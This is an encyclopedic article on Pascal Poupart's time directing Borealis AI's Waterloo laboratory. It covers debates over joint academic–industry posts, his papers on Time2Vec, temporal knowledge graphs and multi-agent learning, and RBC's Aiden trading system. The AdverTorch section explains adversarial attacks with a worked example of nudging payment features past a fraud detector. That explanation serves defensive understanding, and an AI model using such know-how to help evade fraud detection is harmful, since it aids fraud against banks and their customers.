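# Pascal Poupart at Borealis AI and in industrial AI research

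## Poupart's move to Borealis AI in 2018 and his case for joint research

Pascal Poupart is a professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. His best-known work is on reinforcement learning, a way of training a program to choose actions by rewarding good outcomes over time. From 2018 to 2020, while still a professor, he also directed the Waterloo laboratory of Borealis AI, the artificial intelligence research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC). Technology companies were making many such arrangements with professors at the time, and computer scientists publicly disagreed about whether these helped research or weakened universities. In early 2018, Poupart argued in a national newspaper that AI develops best where universities and companies work together.

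### The bank's research institute

In October 2016 RBC (2016), Canada's largest bank, announced a group called RBC Research in Machine Learning. The bank gave it premises at the University of Toronto and chose as its head Foteini Agrafioti, an inventor who had co-founded the company behind a wearable device that verifies its owner's identity. From the start, the group was meant to publish new research with academics and help the bank's existing machine learning teams. It took the name Borealis AI, and the bank now calls it RBC Borealis. According to Borealis AI's later account, the team began with three people: Agrafioti, a director of research partnerships, and the bank's vice-president of innovation.

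That director, Eirene Seiradaki, explained the reasoning in the institute's first blog post, which was written to recruit researchers. She wrote that Canada trained excellent AI researchers but lost them to the United States because it had too few world-class laboratories. She said RBC could offer decades of market data and the computing power to use it, and promised that researchers would direct their own work and publish it in leading academic venues. Agrafioti gave a more commercial account in the Rotman School of Management's *RBC's chief science officer on AI, bias and explainability*. She said that banks use data every day to make decisions about risk, fraud and computer security, and that newer methods could improve on the statistical systems the industry had always used.

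The institute opened offices on the Toronto and Alberta campuses. In November 2017 RBC Borealis (2017) announced a third laboratory, in Montreal, with the McGill University professor Jackie Cheung as academic advisor. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported that a Washington State professor had joined the Edmonton office that same month. Early in 2018 the technology site Techvibes reported in *Borealis AI Adds Top Talent in Push for Ethical AI* that the Toronto and Edmonton offices had roughly 45 researchers. Poupart was therefore one of several professors the institute recruited for its laboratories within a few months.

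### Poupart's research and company work before 2018

According to *Pascal Poupart's Homepage*, Poupart earned his first degree at McGill, a master's at the University of British Columbia and a doctorate at the University of Toronto, which he finished in 2005. He specialised in reasoning under uncertainty, the study of how a program should act when it has only partial or unreliable information. *Pascal Poupart*, a profile by CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that appointed him to a chair in 2018, highlights his algorithms for decision processes and two of their uses: helping people with dementia through daily activities, and automated dialogue.

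A hockey project was fairly typical of the problems Poupart liked. In the University of Waterloo's *Improving hockey and health with artificial intelligence* (2017), he described work with HockeyTech, a local company that analyses data from games. The researchers put one transmitter in the puck and one on each player. A program had to work out from the positions alone who had possession, whether a pass had succeeded and whether a shot was on goal. The game moves too fast for anyone to be certain of these things. Scorers in professional hockey record shots by hand, and Poupart expected automation to make the records cheap enough for amateur rinks.

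He was also interested in programs that learn about one person, where there is never much data. Such a program has to learn from whatever feedback it gets, including implicit feedback such as a user's complaint that an answer was off topic.

When Borealis AI hired Poupart in 2018, the applications it listed did not include finance. He had already advised companies or run projects with them from the university, but this was a research post inside one. The institute named Huawei, Google, Intel and Ford among his collaborators, and his own biography lists two Google research awards from 2007 and 2008. In 2017 and 2018 he was a scientific advisor to Element AI, a Montreal AI company, and to DialPad, which makes business telephone software. He had a similar role at ProNavigator, a supplier of software to insurers, from 2017 to 2019, overlapping with his time at Borealis AI.

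### The appointment of February 2018

On 5 February 2018, Borealis AI (2018) announced that Poupart and Marcus Brubaker, a computer vision specialist at York University, were joining as senior researchers. Poupart would split his time between the institute and teaching at Waterloo, where his team would work in close contact with the Toronto centre. Poupart's biography lists a more senior title for 2018 to 2020, research director and principal research scientist of the Waterloo laboratory. The same title appears in *Pascal Poupart*, a profile by the Vector Institute in Toronto, where he holds a chair.

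Poupart gave two reasons for the move in the announcement. He said that companies were advancing the field alongside universities, and that he could go on working on "the things I'm passionate about as a scientist" and turn the results into advances that would reach people through the bank. The statement is short, and press offices commonly edit such statements, but it is the most direct record of his reasons. The institute, not Poupart, called financial services "a natural next step in his career" in the same announcement.

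Agrafioti made a different case for the appointments, about keeping talent in the country. Researchers from Canadian universities could now continue their work for Canadian companies, she told Techvibes, and a few years earlier they could not. She added that markets are complex and ambiguous, which made specialists in uncertainty a good fit. Poupart's own statement contains nothing about a brain drain. (Anyone who looks the announcement up on the institute's website will find a slightly altered text, since RBC Borealis has put its present name into the old quotations, Poupart's among them.)

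The promise about teaching seems to have held. Poupart lists five courses on his homepage for the calendar years 2018 to 2020, the same number as for 2015 to 2017. This count leaves out the supervision of graduate students, though, which a second job might be expected to affect first.

### The *Globe and Mail* article

Poupart's article, "How we can leverage AI to bridge academia and business", appeared in the *Globe and Mail*, a Canadian national newspaper, at about the same time. He wrote it as a Borealis AI researcher, so he had a stake in the arrangement he was recommending. The university posted a summary on 4 February, the day before the bank announced his appointment, and introduced him only by his university roles.

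The University of Waterloo's *Pascal Poupart discusses using AI as a bridge between academia and business* (2018) summarises the case for joint research. AI has attracted both major universities and some of the world's biggest companies, which want to use it on the problems of their industries, and one forecast had global spending on AI passing US$57 billion by 2021. On this argument, the best applications come from hybrid approaches, "where science meets product development", so a bridge between academic researchers and industry leaders would make it more efficient to develop AI into "a tool for human progress".

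Poupart's case depends almost entirely on his claim about hybrid approaches. The spending forecast is evidence that companies want AI, but not that they get better AI by working with professors than by hiring engineers or buying a finished product. "Bridge" is also vague. It could mean a research contract, a student placement, a few days of advice or a job split between two employers, and these differ greatly in what they demand of a university. Poupart had already tried the less demanding forms, while the evidence that has come out since is mostly about split jobs.

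### Canada's gap between research and use

Canada is a good test of the argument because it has plenty of researchers but has been slow to use what they produce. *AI Is Not Rocket Science* (Leyton-Brown, Heeren and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Toronto think tank the C.D. Howe Institute, cites rankings that put Canada second in the world for top-tier AI researchers, with a tenth of the total, and 20th among OECD countries for business adoption of AI. The adoption ranking uses data from 2021, the year after Poupart left the bank.

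Their explanation is that AI has no natural industry. A rocket scientist knows which companies to call, but an AI researcher specialises in a method, applies it to medicine one year and to something else the next, and describes the work in terms that company directors cannot follow. Directors do not know whom to ask, and professors are rarely good at selling themselves to small firms. Public programmes that match a company's contribution with government money help, but they are designed for projects of about a year, rely on graduate students as the point of contact, and involve deadlines, peer review and negotiations over intellectual property.

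A joint appointment removes most of that friction for one company, because the firm has its expert on staff and the expert has time to learn the business. Leyton-Brown and colleagues also give a better argument for hybrid work than the university's summary does. They write that AI methods change so quickly that people who only apply them soon fall behind, so good applications need someone still active in the core discipline. A professor who keeps a research group meets that requirement.

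Their four proposals are a matchmaking office, consulting in exchange for student scholarships, teams that combine an AI researcher with a domain expert and a company, and much more training. They do not include joint appointments. The proposals would help firms that could never run a laboratory, unlike RBC, which could afford several.

Businesses' use of AI has also grown. According to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the year before the spring of 2026, up from 12.2% a year earlier and 6.1% in 2024. The latest figure is based on 9,251 responses. In finance and insurance the share was 40.4%, second only to information and cultural industries, so a partnership between a university and a bank helps one of the sectors that need it least. The most common uses were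 data analytics, text analytics and chatbots, for all of which a firm can often buy a finished product. Businesses most often named cybersecurity or privacy (13.4%) as a limit on their use of AI, followed by cost (10.6%), while 40% of all businesses considered AI irrelevant to what they do. These figures suggest that much of the recent growth can happen without professors, though they don't show that Poupart was wrong in 2018, when there were fewer finished products to buy.

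### What universities lose when professors go

When AI professors leave universities, the harm that economists have measured most carefully is to students. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024) counted 211 such departures between 2004 and 2018, 149 to jobs in industry and 62 to found companies. They compared these departures with a sample of 504 AI startup founders who had graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018. A rise of one standard deviation in their measure of tenured departures, four to six years before a class graduated, was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders in that class and 20% less early funding for the class's AI startups, a drop of about $1.66 million.

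Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect. Gofman and Jin infer that those students had already learned something from the professor, while students who enrolled after the departure could not. They found no matching decline in startups in other areas of information technology, which counts against the explanation that the affected universities were getting worse in general.

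If the harm comes from lost teaching, a professor who keeps teaching should cause much less of it, and Poupart's course list is good evidence in his favour on this point. But the 211 cases include partial as well as full departures, so an arrangement like his might itself count as a departure. The headline estimates combine both kinds, so they don't show how much, if anything, Waterloo lost.

In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) reconstructed researchers' careers from the affiliations listed on 786,118 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020. They paired each researcher who moved to industry with one who stayed in academia, matching them on main field, yearly output, citations, gender and length of observed career. Those who moved gained citations at first, but the gain shrank the longer they stayed in industry. They interpret this as a loss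 of public knowledge, though citations are a rough proxy for influence and matching on published records cannot capture every reason a person leaves. The finding has little bearing on Poupart, because the decline came with long stays in industry, and he spent about two years at the bank without leaving the university.

Neither study addresses critics' complaint about part-time posts in particular. In September 2018, seven months after Poupart's appointment, Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018) reported on "dual affiliation", Facebook's name for professors dividing their time between its laboratories and their universities. Facebook had hired at least a dozen researchers this way. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, spent 80% of his time at the company and remained a professor at New York University. Ben Recht, a professor at Berkeley, and two co-authors attacked the model in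 a blog post, "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", arguing that it harmed students and hindered research. Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who had joined Facebook and still advised students, replied that researchers there chose their own topics, published freely and spent less time chasing grants.

This objection applies to Poupart even though he kept teaching, because it concerns divided loyalty as well as divided hours. Its force depends on how he split his time. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, told Axios that an even split might work where 80–20 did not. No figure has been published for Poupart, so outsiders cannot tell which of these his split was closer to. The critics Axios interviewed would have preferred companies simply to fund university research through endowed chairs, fellowships and grants.

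Hugo Larochelle became scientific director of Mila, the Montreal AI institute, in September 2025 after nearly a decade at Google. Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Mila's Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won't* that he thinks academics should take up problems that get less attention from industry, such as training models with far less energy or building systems that keep learning, as well as uses in health care and the environment that may not be profitable soon. He also said he left Google partly because it had grown more reluctant to publish and to collaborate with academics.

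His point about neglected problems is an argument for strong universities, and a professor can accept it while spending part of the week at a bank. It applies to a joint appointment only insofar as the professor spends hours on the company's questions. The point about secrecy is more serious for Poupart's argument, since joint research is of little use to science if the results can't be shared. In 2018 companies were still publishing heavily. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers with industry authors at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has declined notably since. Academics also tended to lead the joint work. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that about 80% of collaborative papers had a first author from a university, a share that has barely changed since the early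 2010s. First authorship usually shows who wrote the paper, but it is harder to tell from it who chose the question.

Larochelle's view on talent is close to Agrafioti's. He told Hemmadi that the laboratories of Google, Meta and others brought researchers to Montreal or kept them there, and that some later joined local companies, started their own or taught at local universities. It is hard to judge from Poupart's case whether Borealis AI did the same for Waterloo, because he had been working in Ontario for years and said nothing in the announcement about considering leaving.

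## The Waterloo laboratory and its published research, 2018–2020

Within months of hiring Poupart, Borealis AI, RBC's research institute, planned to open a laboratory beside the University of Waterloo with him as research director. It announced the plan when the university launched an AI institute, Waterloo.ai, with Borealis AI as a founding partner. The laboratory was due to open in September, almost certainly of 2018.

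Borealis AI's Waterloo laboratory was in evolv1, a new zero-carbon office building in the university's research park. R+T Park's *evolv1, Canada's First Zero-Carbon Building, Officially Opens Its Doors* reports that the laboratory was announced at the building's official opening. Waterloo was the institute's fifth location, after Vancouver, Edmonton, Toronto and Montreal, according to BetaKit's *Borealis AI opens R&D lab at evolv1 in Waterloo*. The institute later held its own event there for academics and local companies, though the exact date is unclear. RBC Borealis describes an office modelled on a campus, with a teachers' lounge and a science lab. It also reports that Poupart would head the scientific committee of the Leader's Prize, a national competition to automate fact-checking.

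The survey article *Representation Learning for Dynamic Graphs* (Kazemi, Goel and colleagues, 2020), in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, is the best evidence of who worked at the laboratory. It lists Waterloo addresses for Poupart, Kshitij Jain, Ivan Kobyzev, Akshay Sethi and Peter Forsyth, and Montreal addresses for the first two authors, Seyed Mehran Kazemi and Rishab Goel. The laboratory may have had other staff who were not authors on this article.

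### Networks that change over time

The survey covers graphs, meaning networks of items (nodes) and the links between them. Much of a bank's data has this form, and Kazemi and colleagues mention payments from customers to merchants and supply chains between companies. In a dynamic graph, the items and links change over time.

A continuous-time graph records changes to a network as an initial state and a list of events, each with its exact time. A discrete-time graph records them as a series of snapshots at regular intervals. Snapshots are generally easier to model but can lose information. For example, if a link appears on a Tuesday and disappears that Thursday, snapshots taken every Monday will miss it.

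Researchers had developed many methods for networks that change over time, but described them in incompatible notation. Kazemi and colleagues organized these methods by splitting each into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the changing network into an embedding for each item, a list of numbers meant to hold the information the model needs about that item. The decoder uses the embeddings to make a prediction, such as whether two items will become linked or which category an item belongs to. Some encoders combine past snapshots of the network, some follow random walks through it, and others process events in order. Decoders predict either when something will happen or what is true at a given time.

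A model usually learns both parts together. It starts with random numbers, makes predictions, measures the error and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. The data for link prediction contain only links that exist, so researchers generate pairs that are probably not linked and train the model to distinguish them from the linked pairs.

Dividing a model into an encoder and a decoder also shows where it fails. If the encoder records only how many links point to each company, two companies with two suppliers each will get the same embedding, however different they are otherwise, and no decoder can distinguish them.

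Kazemi and colleagues also distinguish filling in missing facts about the past from forecasting, which is usually harder. An example of the first is working out who won the 2002 World Cup from a database that lacks the answer, and an example of the second is predicting the next winner. Their framework lets researchers combine the encoder of one model with the decoder of another if the embeddings are compatible. Poupart and his colleagues similarly designed two methods as parts that other people could put into their own models.

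### Time2Vec and its later use

Kazemi, Goel and colleagues (2019) proposed *Time2Vec*, a replacement for the single number that usually represents time in a model. A plain count of days shows that time is passing, but the model has to learn that shops are busier at weekends. Programmers often add features such as the day of the week, which takes work and some knowledge of the problem.

Time2Vec turns a time τ into a list of k + 1 numbers. One is linear, ωτ + φ, and can follow trends that continue in one direction. The other k are periodic, usually sin(ωτ + φ), each with its own frequency ω and shift φ. The model learns every ω and φ from the data. If τ counts days, a sine with ω = 2π/7 repeats every week.

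The choice of time unit doesn't limit what the method can represent. Switching from days to hours multiplies every time value by 24, and dividing every frequency by 24 leaves the output unchanged.

In the simplest experiment, the model had to identify the multiples of seven among the numbers 1 to 365. It trained on the first three-quarters and classified the rest perfectly. In many runs, one of the main sine functions had a frequency of about 0.898, very close to 2π/7, and a shift of about π/2, which puts its peaks on the multiples of seven. When Kazemi and colleagues replaced the sine with a function that does not repeat, the model classified every number as not a multiple of seven.

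They then turned to five more realistic datasets:

- images of handwritten digits, converted into sequences of times
- recordings of spoken digits
- badges that users earned on Stack Overflow, a website for programmers
- songs that people played on Last.FM
- papers that people saved on CiteULike

The baseline was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it, and it received time as an extra input. Replacing that input with Time2Vec improved the results in most cases and never made them worse. On the Last.FM and CiteULike data, Time2Vec also improved two versions of the LSTM that other researchers had designed specifically for irregular events.

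The comparison was mostly fair. Kazemi and colleagues made the LSTM slightly smaller when they added Time2Vec, so the models had almost the same number of parameters. But their main results show only the best of three sizes of Time2Vec, which makes it look slightly better than it should. They also tested the parts of Time2Vec separately on the digit images, where learned frequencies did better than fixed ones and sines did better than the alternatives. Removing the linear term made little difference there but worsened the results on CiteULike. None of the datasets contained financial data.

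Other researchers have since tried Time2Vec on share prices. In *Transformer Encoder and Multi-features Time2Vec for Financial Prediction* (2025), Bui, Chien and colleagues at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest added it to part of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Transformers normally keep track of order with a fixed set of sines, called positional encoding. The researchers compared the two methods on two stock indices and four companies' shares, using the last tenth of the data as the test. Time2Vec had the lower error on all of them except Goldman Sachs. On the NASDAQ index, its typical error was 0.0248, against 0.0382 for positional encoding, on a scale from 0 to 1.

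This evidence is weaker than it looks. The positional encoding results for Chevron and the NASDAQ are identical on all five measures, which suggests a copying error and makes one of the five wins doubtful. Bui and colleagues also averaged prices over 14 days before making predictions, which made them easier to predict than daily prices. They did not report whether the model beat the simplest forecast (that prices stay the same) or whether anyone could have made money using it.

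Users in medicine have had to adapt Time2Vec. *CORE-BEHRT* (2024), which describes a model of patients' health records, reports that training was somewhat unstable with Time2Vec "out of the box". Rescaling the times so that a year became roughly 1, and capping the linear term, solved most of the problem. This is consistent with the point about units, since frequencies that a model can represent may still be hard to learn in training. *Learning Longitudinal Stress Dynamics from Irregular Self-Reports via Time Embeddings* (2025) describes a variant for people's reports of their own stress. It uses squares and square roots in place of the sines, which are useful when the data have a rhythm.

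### Facts with dates

A knowledge graph stores facts as links, such as "Mary liked *The Godfather*", and a temporal knowledge graph also gives each fact a date. These graphs are always incomplete, so researchers build models to fill in the missing facts. In *Diachronic Embedding for Temporal Knowledge Graph Completion*, Goel, Kazemi and colleagues (2019) objected that existing models gave Mary a single embedding for all dates, even though whether she liked the film in 1995 depends on what she was like then.

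In a diachronic embedding, some of an item's numbers stay fixed and others take the form a·sin(wt + b), where t is time. The model learns a, w and b separately for each item. For each changing number, a controls how much it matters, w controls how fast it changes, and b controls where in its cycle it starts. With a = 2, w = π/2 and b = 0, the number is 0, 2, 0 and −2 at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

These numbers then go into a scoring rule, which gives more likely facts a higher score. One common rule, DistMult, multiplies the corresponding numbers for the two items and the relation between them, then adds up the products. If the other item and the relation both have a 1 in this position, the feature adds 2 to a fact's score at t = 1 and subtracts 2 from it at t = 3. The model can therefore give the same fact a high score on one date and a low score on another, which it needs to do for facts such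 as who is president. Real dates have a year, month and day, so Goel and colleagues calculated the changing features separately for each and added them together.

Goel and colleagues ran their main test on ICEWS14, a set of 90,730 dated political events from 2014. They hid one of the two items in each test fact and had the model rank candidates for the gap. They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer, so a perfect score is 1. If the right answers to three questions come first, second and fourth, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58. They got their best results by adding diachronic embeddings to SimplE, an existing model that ignores dates. They also used two other sets of political events, one covering 2005 to 2015 and one called GDELT.

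| Model | ICEWS14 | ICEWS05-15 | GDELT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimplE with diachronic embedding | 0.526 | 0.513 | 0.230 |
| TA-DistMult, the best earlier model with dates | 0.477 | 0.474 | 0.206 |
| SimplE without dates | 0.458 | 0.478 | 0.206 |

The comparison with plain SimplE is the most informative because only the treatment of time differs. The lead over TA-DistMult partly reflects a better scoring rule. When Goel and colleagues combined diachronic embeddings with DistMult, the rule TA-DistMult uses, the resulting model scored 0.501 on ICEWS14, so about half of the lead remained.

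Diachronic embeddings also worked for dates missing from the training data. When the researchers removed the 5th, 15th and 25th of every month from training and tested on those days, DistMult scored 0.452 with diachronic embeddings and 0.410 without them. Letting the relations change over time as well did not help.

Goel and colleagues also proved that their version of SimplE is "fully expressive", meaning that for any set of true and false dated facts, some choice of numbers classifies all of them correctly. No one had proved this for a temporal model before. The result has little bearing on practice, because for data the size of ICEWS14 the proof's construction needs embeddings with more than half a billion numbers each, and the experiments used 100.

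These were leading scores in 2019, but newer methods, starting with TNTComplEx in 2020, have done better on ICEWS14. The scores also measure how well a model fills in missing facts, and the model may use facts from after the date in question. A bank that wants to know which customer will miss a payment next month needs a forecast, which Goel and colleagues treat as a fundamentally different problem.

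It is unclear how much of this work happened in Waterloo, because *Time2Vec* and the diachronic embedding paper list only Borealis AI as an affiliation, without a city. Goel and Kazemi were equal first authors of the diachronic paper. If they were already in Montreal, as they were by the time of the survey, most of the work on that paper probably happened there. Poupart and Marcus Brubaker, who had joined the institute with him, co-authored both papers.

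### Learning among many agents

The fourth paper is closer to Poupart's usual field. Reinforcement learning becomes much harder when many programs, or agents, learn together, because the best action for each depends on what the others do. Ten agents with five possible actions each have nearly ten million combinations between them. Mean field methods avoid considering every combination by having each agent track only the average action of its neighbours, which works well if the neighbours behave alike.

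*Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues, 2020) dealt with neighbouring agents that don't all behave alike. Each agent sorts the others into types and tracks one average for each type. Poupart was in Borealis AI's Waterloo office, and his co-authors Matthew Taylor and Nidhi Hegde were in its Edmonton office. The first author, Sriram Ganapathi Subramanian of the University of Waterloo, did the work as an intern at Borealis AI. Poupart had recommended this kind of link between a university and a company in the *Globe and Mail*.

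They give a small example. An agent can spin up or down, and it has four neighbours. It earns 2 points for matching both its left and top neighbours, and loses 2 for matching both its right and bottom neighbours. In one situation, the left and top neighbours spin up and the other two spin down, so the agent should spin up. In another, all four are reversed and it should spin down. Two of the four neighbours spin up in both situations, so an agent that tracks a single average can't tell them apart. After meeting the first situation twice, it estimates that spinning up is worth 0.38 and spinning down −0.38, so it makes the wrong choice in the second. An agent that tracks the two pairs separately keeps a separate estimate for each situation. It still has to meet the second situation once to learn what to do there, but what it learned from the first no longer misleads it.

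In theory, more types make the approximation more accurate, but they also require more computing. Subramanian and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error that shrinks as agents get closer to the average of their type, and if every agent has its own type, nothing is approximated.

The researchers tested the method in three simulated games against two earlier mean field algorithms and one in which each agent learns independently. Each algorithm trained for 2,000 games before competing against the others, and the researchers repeated each experiment 50 times. In the first game, four teams of 72 agents fought one another, and the new method won 60% of 1,000 games. The second game added a contest for food. The new method again won most often and finished learning after about 1,500 training games, compared with 1,800 for the others.

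The third game had predators and prey, and the agents were not told in advance which was which. The algorithm grouped agents by their recent actions, since predators attack more and prey move more. For the first 600 training matches it did no better than the other algorithms, and sometimes worse. It still won the most matches in the end, though by a smaller margin than in the first two games.

The 60% figure may overstate the new method's advantage. In the first game each algorithm always played the same team, and the teams had different rewards. The new method's team earned most for attacking the team that the weakest algorithm controlled. In the predator game the researchers rotated the teams to keep the contest fair, so the method's smaller lead there is probably a better guide.

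They suggest stock trading as one use, because some traders avoid risk and others seek it. They did not test the method on market data.

### Patents on the published methods

Borealis AI put code for Time2Vec and diachronic embedding online. Patent applications were also filed on both methods, as is usual for commercial research. Canadian application 3068839 covers Time2Vec. The claims in *Patent 3068839 Summary* (Goel and Eghbali, 2020) include the formula itself and, more broadly, any system that feeds a model periodic functions of time with learned frequencies and shifts. The application was filed on 18 January 2020 and claims priority from a United States filing of January 2019. Examination was requested in December 2023.

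The applicant was almost certainly RBC. A United States application with the same abstract, *System and Method for Time-Dependent Machine Learning Architecture* (Goel, Kazemi and colleagues), led to a patent granted in February 2025, which Patent Leaderboard's *Seyed Mehran KAZEMI* lists under RBC's name. RBC also owns the United States patent on diachronic embedding, *System and method for diachronic machine learning architecture* (Kazemi and Goel, 2023).

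The patents slightly complicate the case for joint research. Other scientists could read the papers and build on them, as the Budapest group did, but a patent can let its owner control commercial use of a published method. Poupart is not listed as an inventor on the American Time2Vec application or the diachronic patent, although he co-authored both papers.

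## Finance and trustworthy machine learning at Borealis AI

Borealis AI changed how it described itself while Poupart worked there. When it announced his appointment in February 2018, it called itself a "curiosity-driven research centre" that worked on problems in "diverse fields", with "a focus on ethical AI that will help communities thrive". By October 2020 its standard description was about solving problems in the financial industry, and it listed responsible AI, natural language processing and reinforcement learning as its three specialities. Finance and trustworthy machine learning (making models robust, fair, private, explainable and compliant with stated limits) were priorities by then.

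There is much less evidence that finance and trustworthy machine learning were priorities of the Waterloo laboratory. RBC Borealis's account of the office's opening described the building and the local technology community but gave no research agenda. Poupart's papers with colleagues at the institute mention finance as a possible use, but he and his colleagues tested their methods on other things, such as political events and simulated battles. None of these papers is mainly about robustness, fairness or privacy. His research on inferring limits from an expert's behaviour, which does belong to trustworthy machine learning, came after he left the bank.

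### Aiden, the trading system

The institute's clearest success in finance from these years is Aiden, which it built with RBC Capital Markets, the bank's investment banking arm. Aiden carries out clients' orders to buy or sell shares. The client chooses the stock, the quantity and the deadline, and Aiden decides when to trade and how aggressively.

Large orders are difficult because they move the price. RBC Borealis' *Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution* gives the example of a buyer who wants 1,750 shares and will pay at most 166.01 for each. Sellers are offering 500 shares at 166.00 and 250 at 166.01. The buyer gets those 750 shares, the order for the other 1,000 stays open, and the next buyer has to pay more. Buying gradually is often cheaper, but a trader who waits too long may have to buy the rest in a hurry at a worse price.

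At each step Aiden picks a level of aggressiveness. At one extreme it buys immediately at the sellers' price, and at the other it does nothing or cancels its open orders. A separate system turns the choice into an order. Aiden bases the choice on several hundred inputs, including recent price changes, the balance between buyers and sellers, the number of shares it still has to trade and how aggressive it has recently been.

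Aiden's reward depends on the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all trades in the share over the period, with larger trades counting for more. If 1,000 shares change hands at $10.00 and 3,000 at $10.20, the VWAP is (1,000 × 10.00 + 3,000 × 10.20)/4,000, or $10.15. If Aiden bought its shares at an average of $10.13, it paid two cents a share less than the VWAP. The VWAP is only known at the end of the period, so Aiden has to determine which of its many earlier choices helped.

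VWAP is an easy benchmark to match with a very large order because the client's own trades are part of the average. A client who makes most of the day's purchases can drive up the price and still pay close to the VWAP.

A neural network produces Aiden's policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation. The network gives each level of aggressiveness a probability, and Aiden picks a level at random according to those probabilities. The network also estimates the total reward to come. Training makes the chosen actions more likely when the actual reward is higher than the estimate and less likely when it is lower. The network keeps a memory from step to step because its inputs at any moment show only part of what is happening in the market.

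This kind of training can be unstable, so the developers used proximal policy optimization, which discourages large changes to the policy. It compares an action's new probability with its old one and stops rewarding the change once the ratio passes a threshold. With a threshold of 1.2, for example, increasing a good action's probability from 0.30 is rewarded only up to 0.36.

Aiden trained in a simulated market based on historical trading data, which was faster than real trading and put no money at risk. The developers could also train several agents that competed in the same simulation. Any simulation of this kind is limited because historical data can't show how other traders would have reacted to an agent's simulated orders.

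RBC Capital Markets (2020) launched Aiden on 14 October 2020 for clients trading American and Canadian shares. It reported that the system could "significantly reduce slippage" (the gap between the expected price and the price paid) against VWAP in the United States, but gave no figure and did not name the algorithms it had compared Aiden with. It also said, again without figures, that Aiden had kept up its performance during the market swings of the COVID-19 pandemic. The following year Shary Mudassir, who helped run the bank's share trading, told Markets Media that clients' feedback had been "stellar" (*RBC to expand AI-based electronic trading platform*). All these claims come from the seller and are too vague for an outsider to tell how much money Aiden saves.

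RBC also advertises that Aiden learns from its experiences in the market and adjusts in real time. According to the technical article, Aiden's inputs and memory do let it respond to new conditions during an order, but the only training that RBC Borealis describes takes place in simulation.

No document shows that Poupart or the Waterloo laboratory worked on Aiden, and he is not among the technical article's six authors. The closest link is that RBC Borealis' product page, *About Aiden*, lists his paper on learning among many agents as related research. That paper suggested stock trading as a use, and Aiden's competing agents face a similar problem. But the technical article does not mention the paper's method of averaging over types of agent. The project is also older than his appointment. According to WatersTechnology's *Inside RBC's Aiden project* (2021), RBC Capital Markets had experimented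 with deep learning for five years before the launch, so the work began in about 2015, before Borealis AI existed.

### RESPECT AI and the institute's safety tools

The institute's 2018 statement about ethical AI was a single phrase in the description at the end of a press release, and neither Poupart nor Agrafioti mentioned ethics in their quoted remarks. Borealis AI launched a fuller programme on 1 October 2020, two weeks before Aiden, with a website called RESPECT AI, which stands for "Responsible, Ethical, Safe, Private, Equitable and Compliant Technology".

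The site covered robustness, data privacy, fairness, model governance and explainability. According to RBC's *New survey shows that businesses want to practice more ethical AI* (2020), only robustness and data privacy came with research code. The other areas offered tutorials, interviews, articles and guidance.

RBC presented the site as help for businesses. In a survey it had commissioned of 622 owners and senior managers of Canadian businesses, 93% reported barriers to using AI ethically, mainly cost, time and a lack of understanding. Businesses could read the site's guidance, but the code was for researchers and, by RBC's own description, "not designed for commercial use".

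The robustness code was AdverTorch, an existing Borealis AI toolbox that RBC said had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It generates adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer, and includes defences against them.

Many small changes to an input can together change a model's decision. Suppose a simple fraud detector adds up 1,000 features of a payment, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and flags the payment if the total is above zero. A fraudster who shifts every feature by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the total reduces it by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1, which is 1. A payment that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2 and goes through.

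In a neural network, the effect of each input depends on the others, so the attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each input would affect the model's error. The attacker then changes the inputs slightly to increase the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats, keeping the total change to each input within a limit ε. In symbols, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximizes L(f(x + δ), y) with no entry of δ larger than ε in absolute value, where x is the original input, y the right answer, f the model and L its error.

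AdverTorch also has scripts for adversarial training, a common defence. At every step of training, the program alters inputs within the limit to make the model's error as large as it can, then adjusts the model to reduce that error. This slows training, often reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs and may not protect against other kinds of attack. The usual limit also suits images better than payments, because the age of an account is harder to change than the brightness of a pixel.

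Borealis AI released AdverTorch under the institute's name. Neither RBC's announcement nor the institute's research page mentions a specific office, and there is no evidence that AdverTorch came from the Waterloo office.

The privacy code generates artificial records that resemble real ones, so that researchers can work without the originals. RBC Borealis describes it as a set of five models that produce "differentially private" data. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. In its basic form, adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where ε is here a privacy setting. An ε of 0.1 allows an increase of about 11%, so the output reveals very little about whether the person was in the data. With an ε of 3, the probability can rise twentyfold. RBC's announcement promised large datasets "without risking the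 exposure of personal identifiable information", which is more than differential privacy guarantees.

The programme and Aiden should have overlapped on explainability. RBC Capital Markets promised clients "measurable and explainable results", but the technical article on Aiden describes no method for explaining the system's choices.

### The Leader's Prize

Poupart's best-documented public role at the institute, apart from running the laboratory, was heading the scientific committee of the Leader's Prize, a fact-checking contest unrelated to finance. The contest used machine learning against misinformation and was not research on making models trustworthy, though accuracy and evidence mattered in both.

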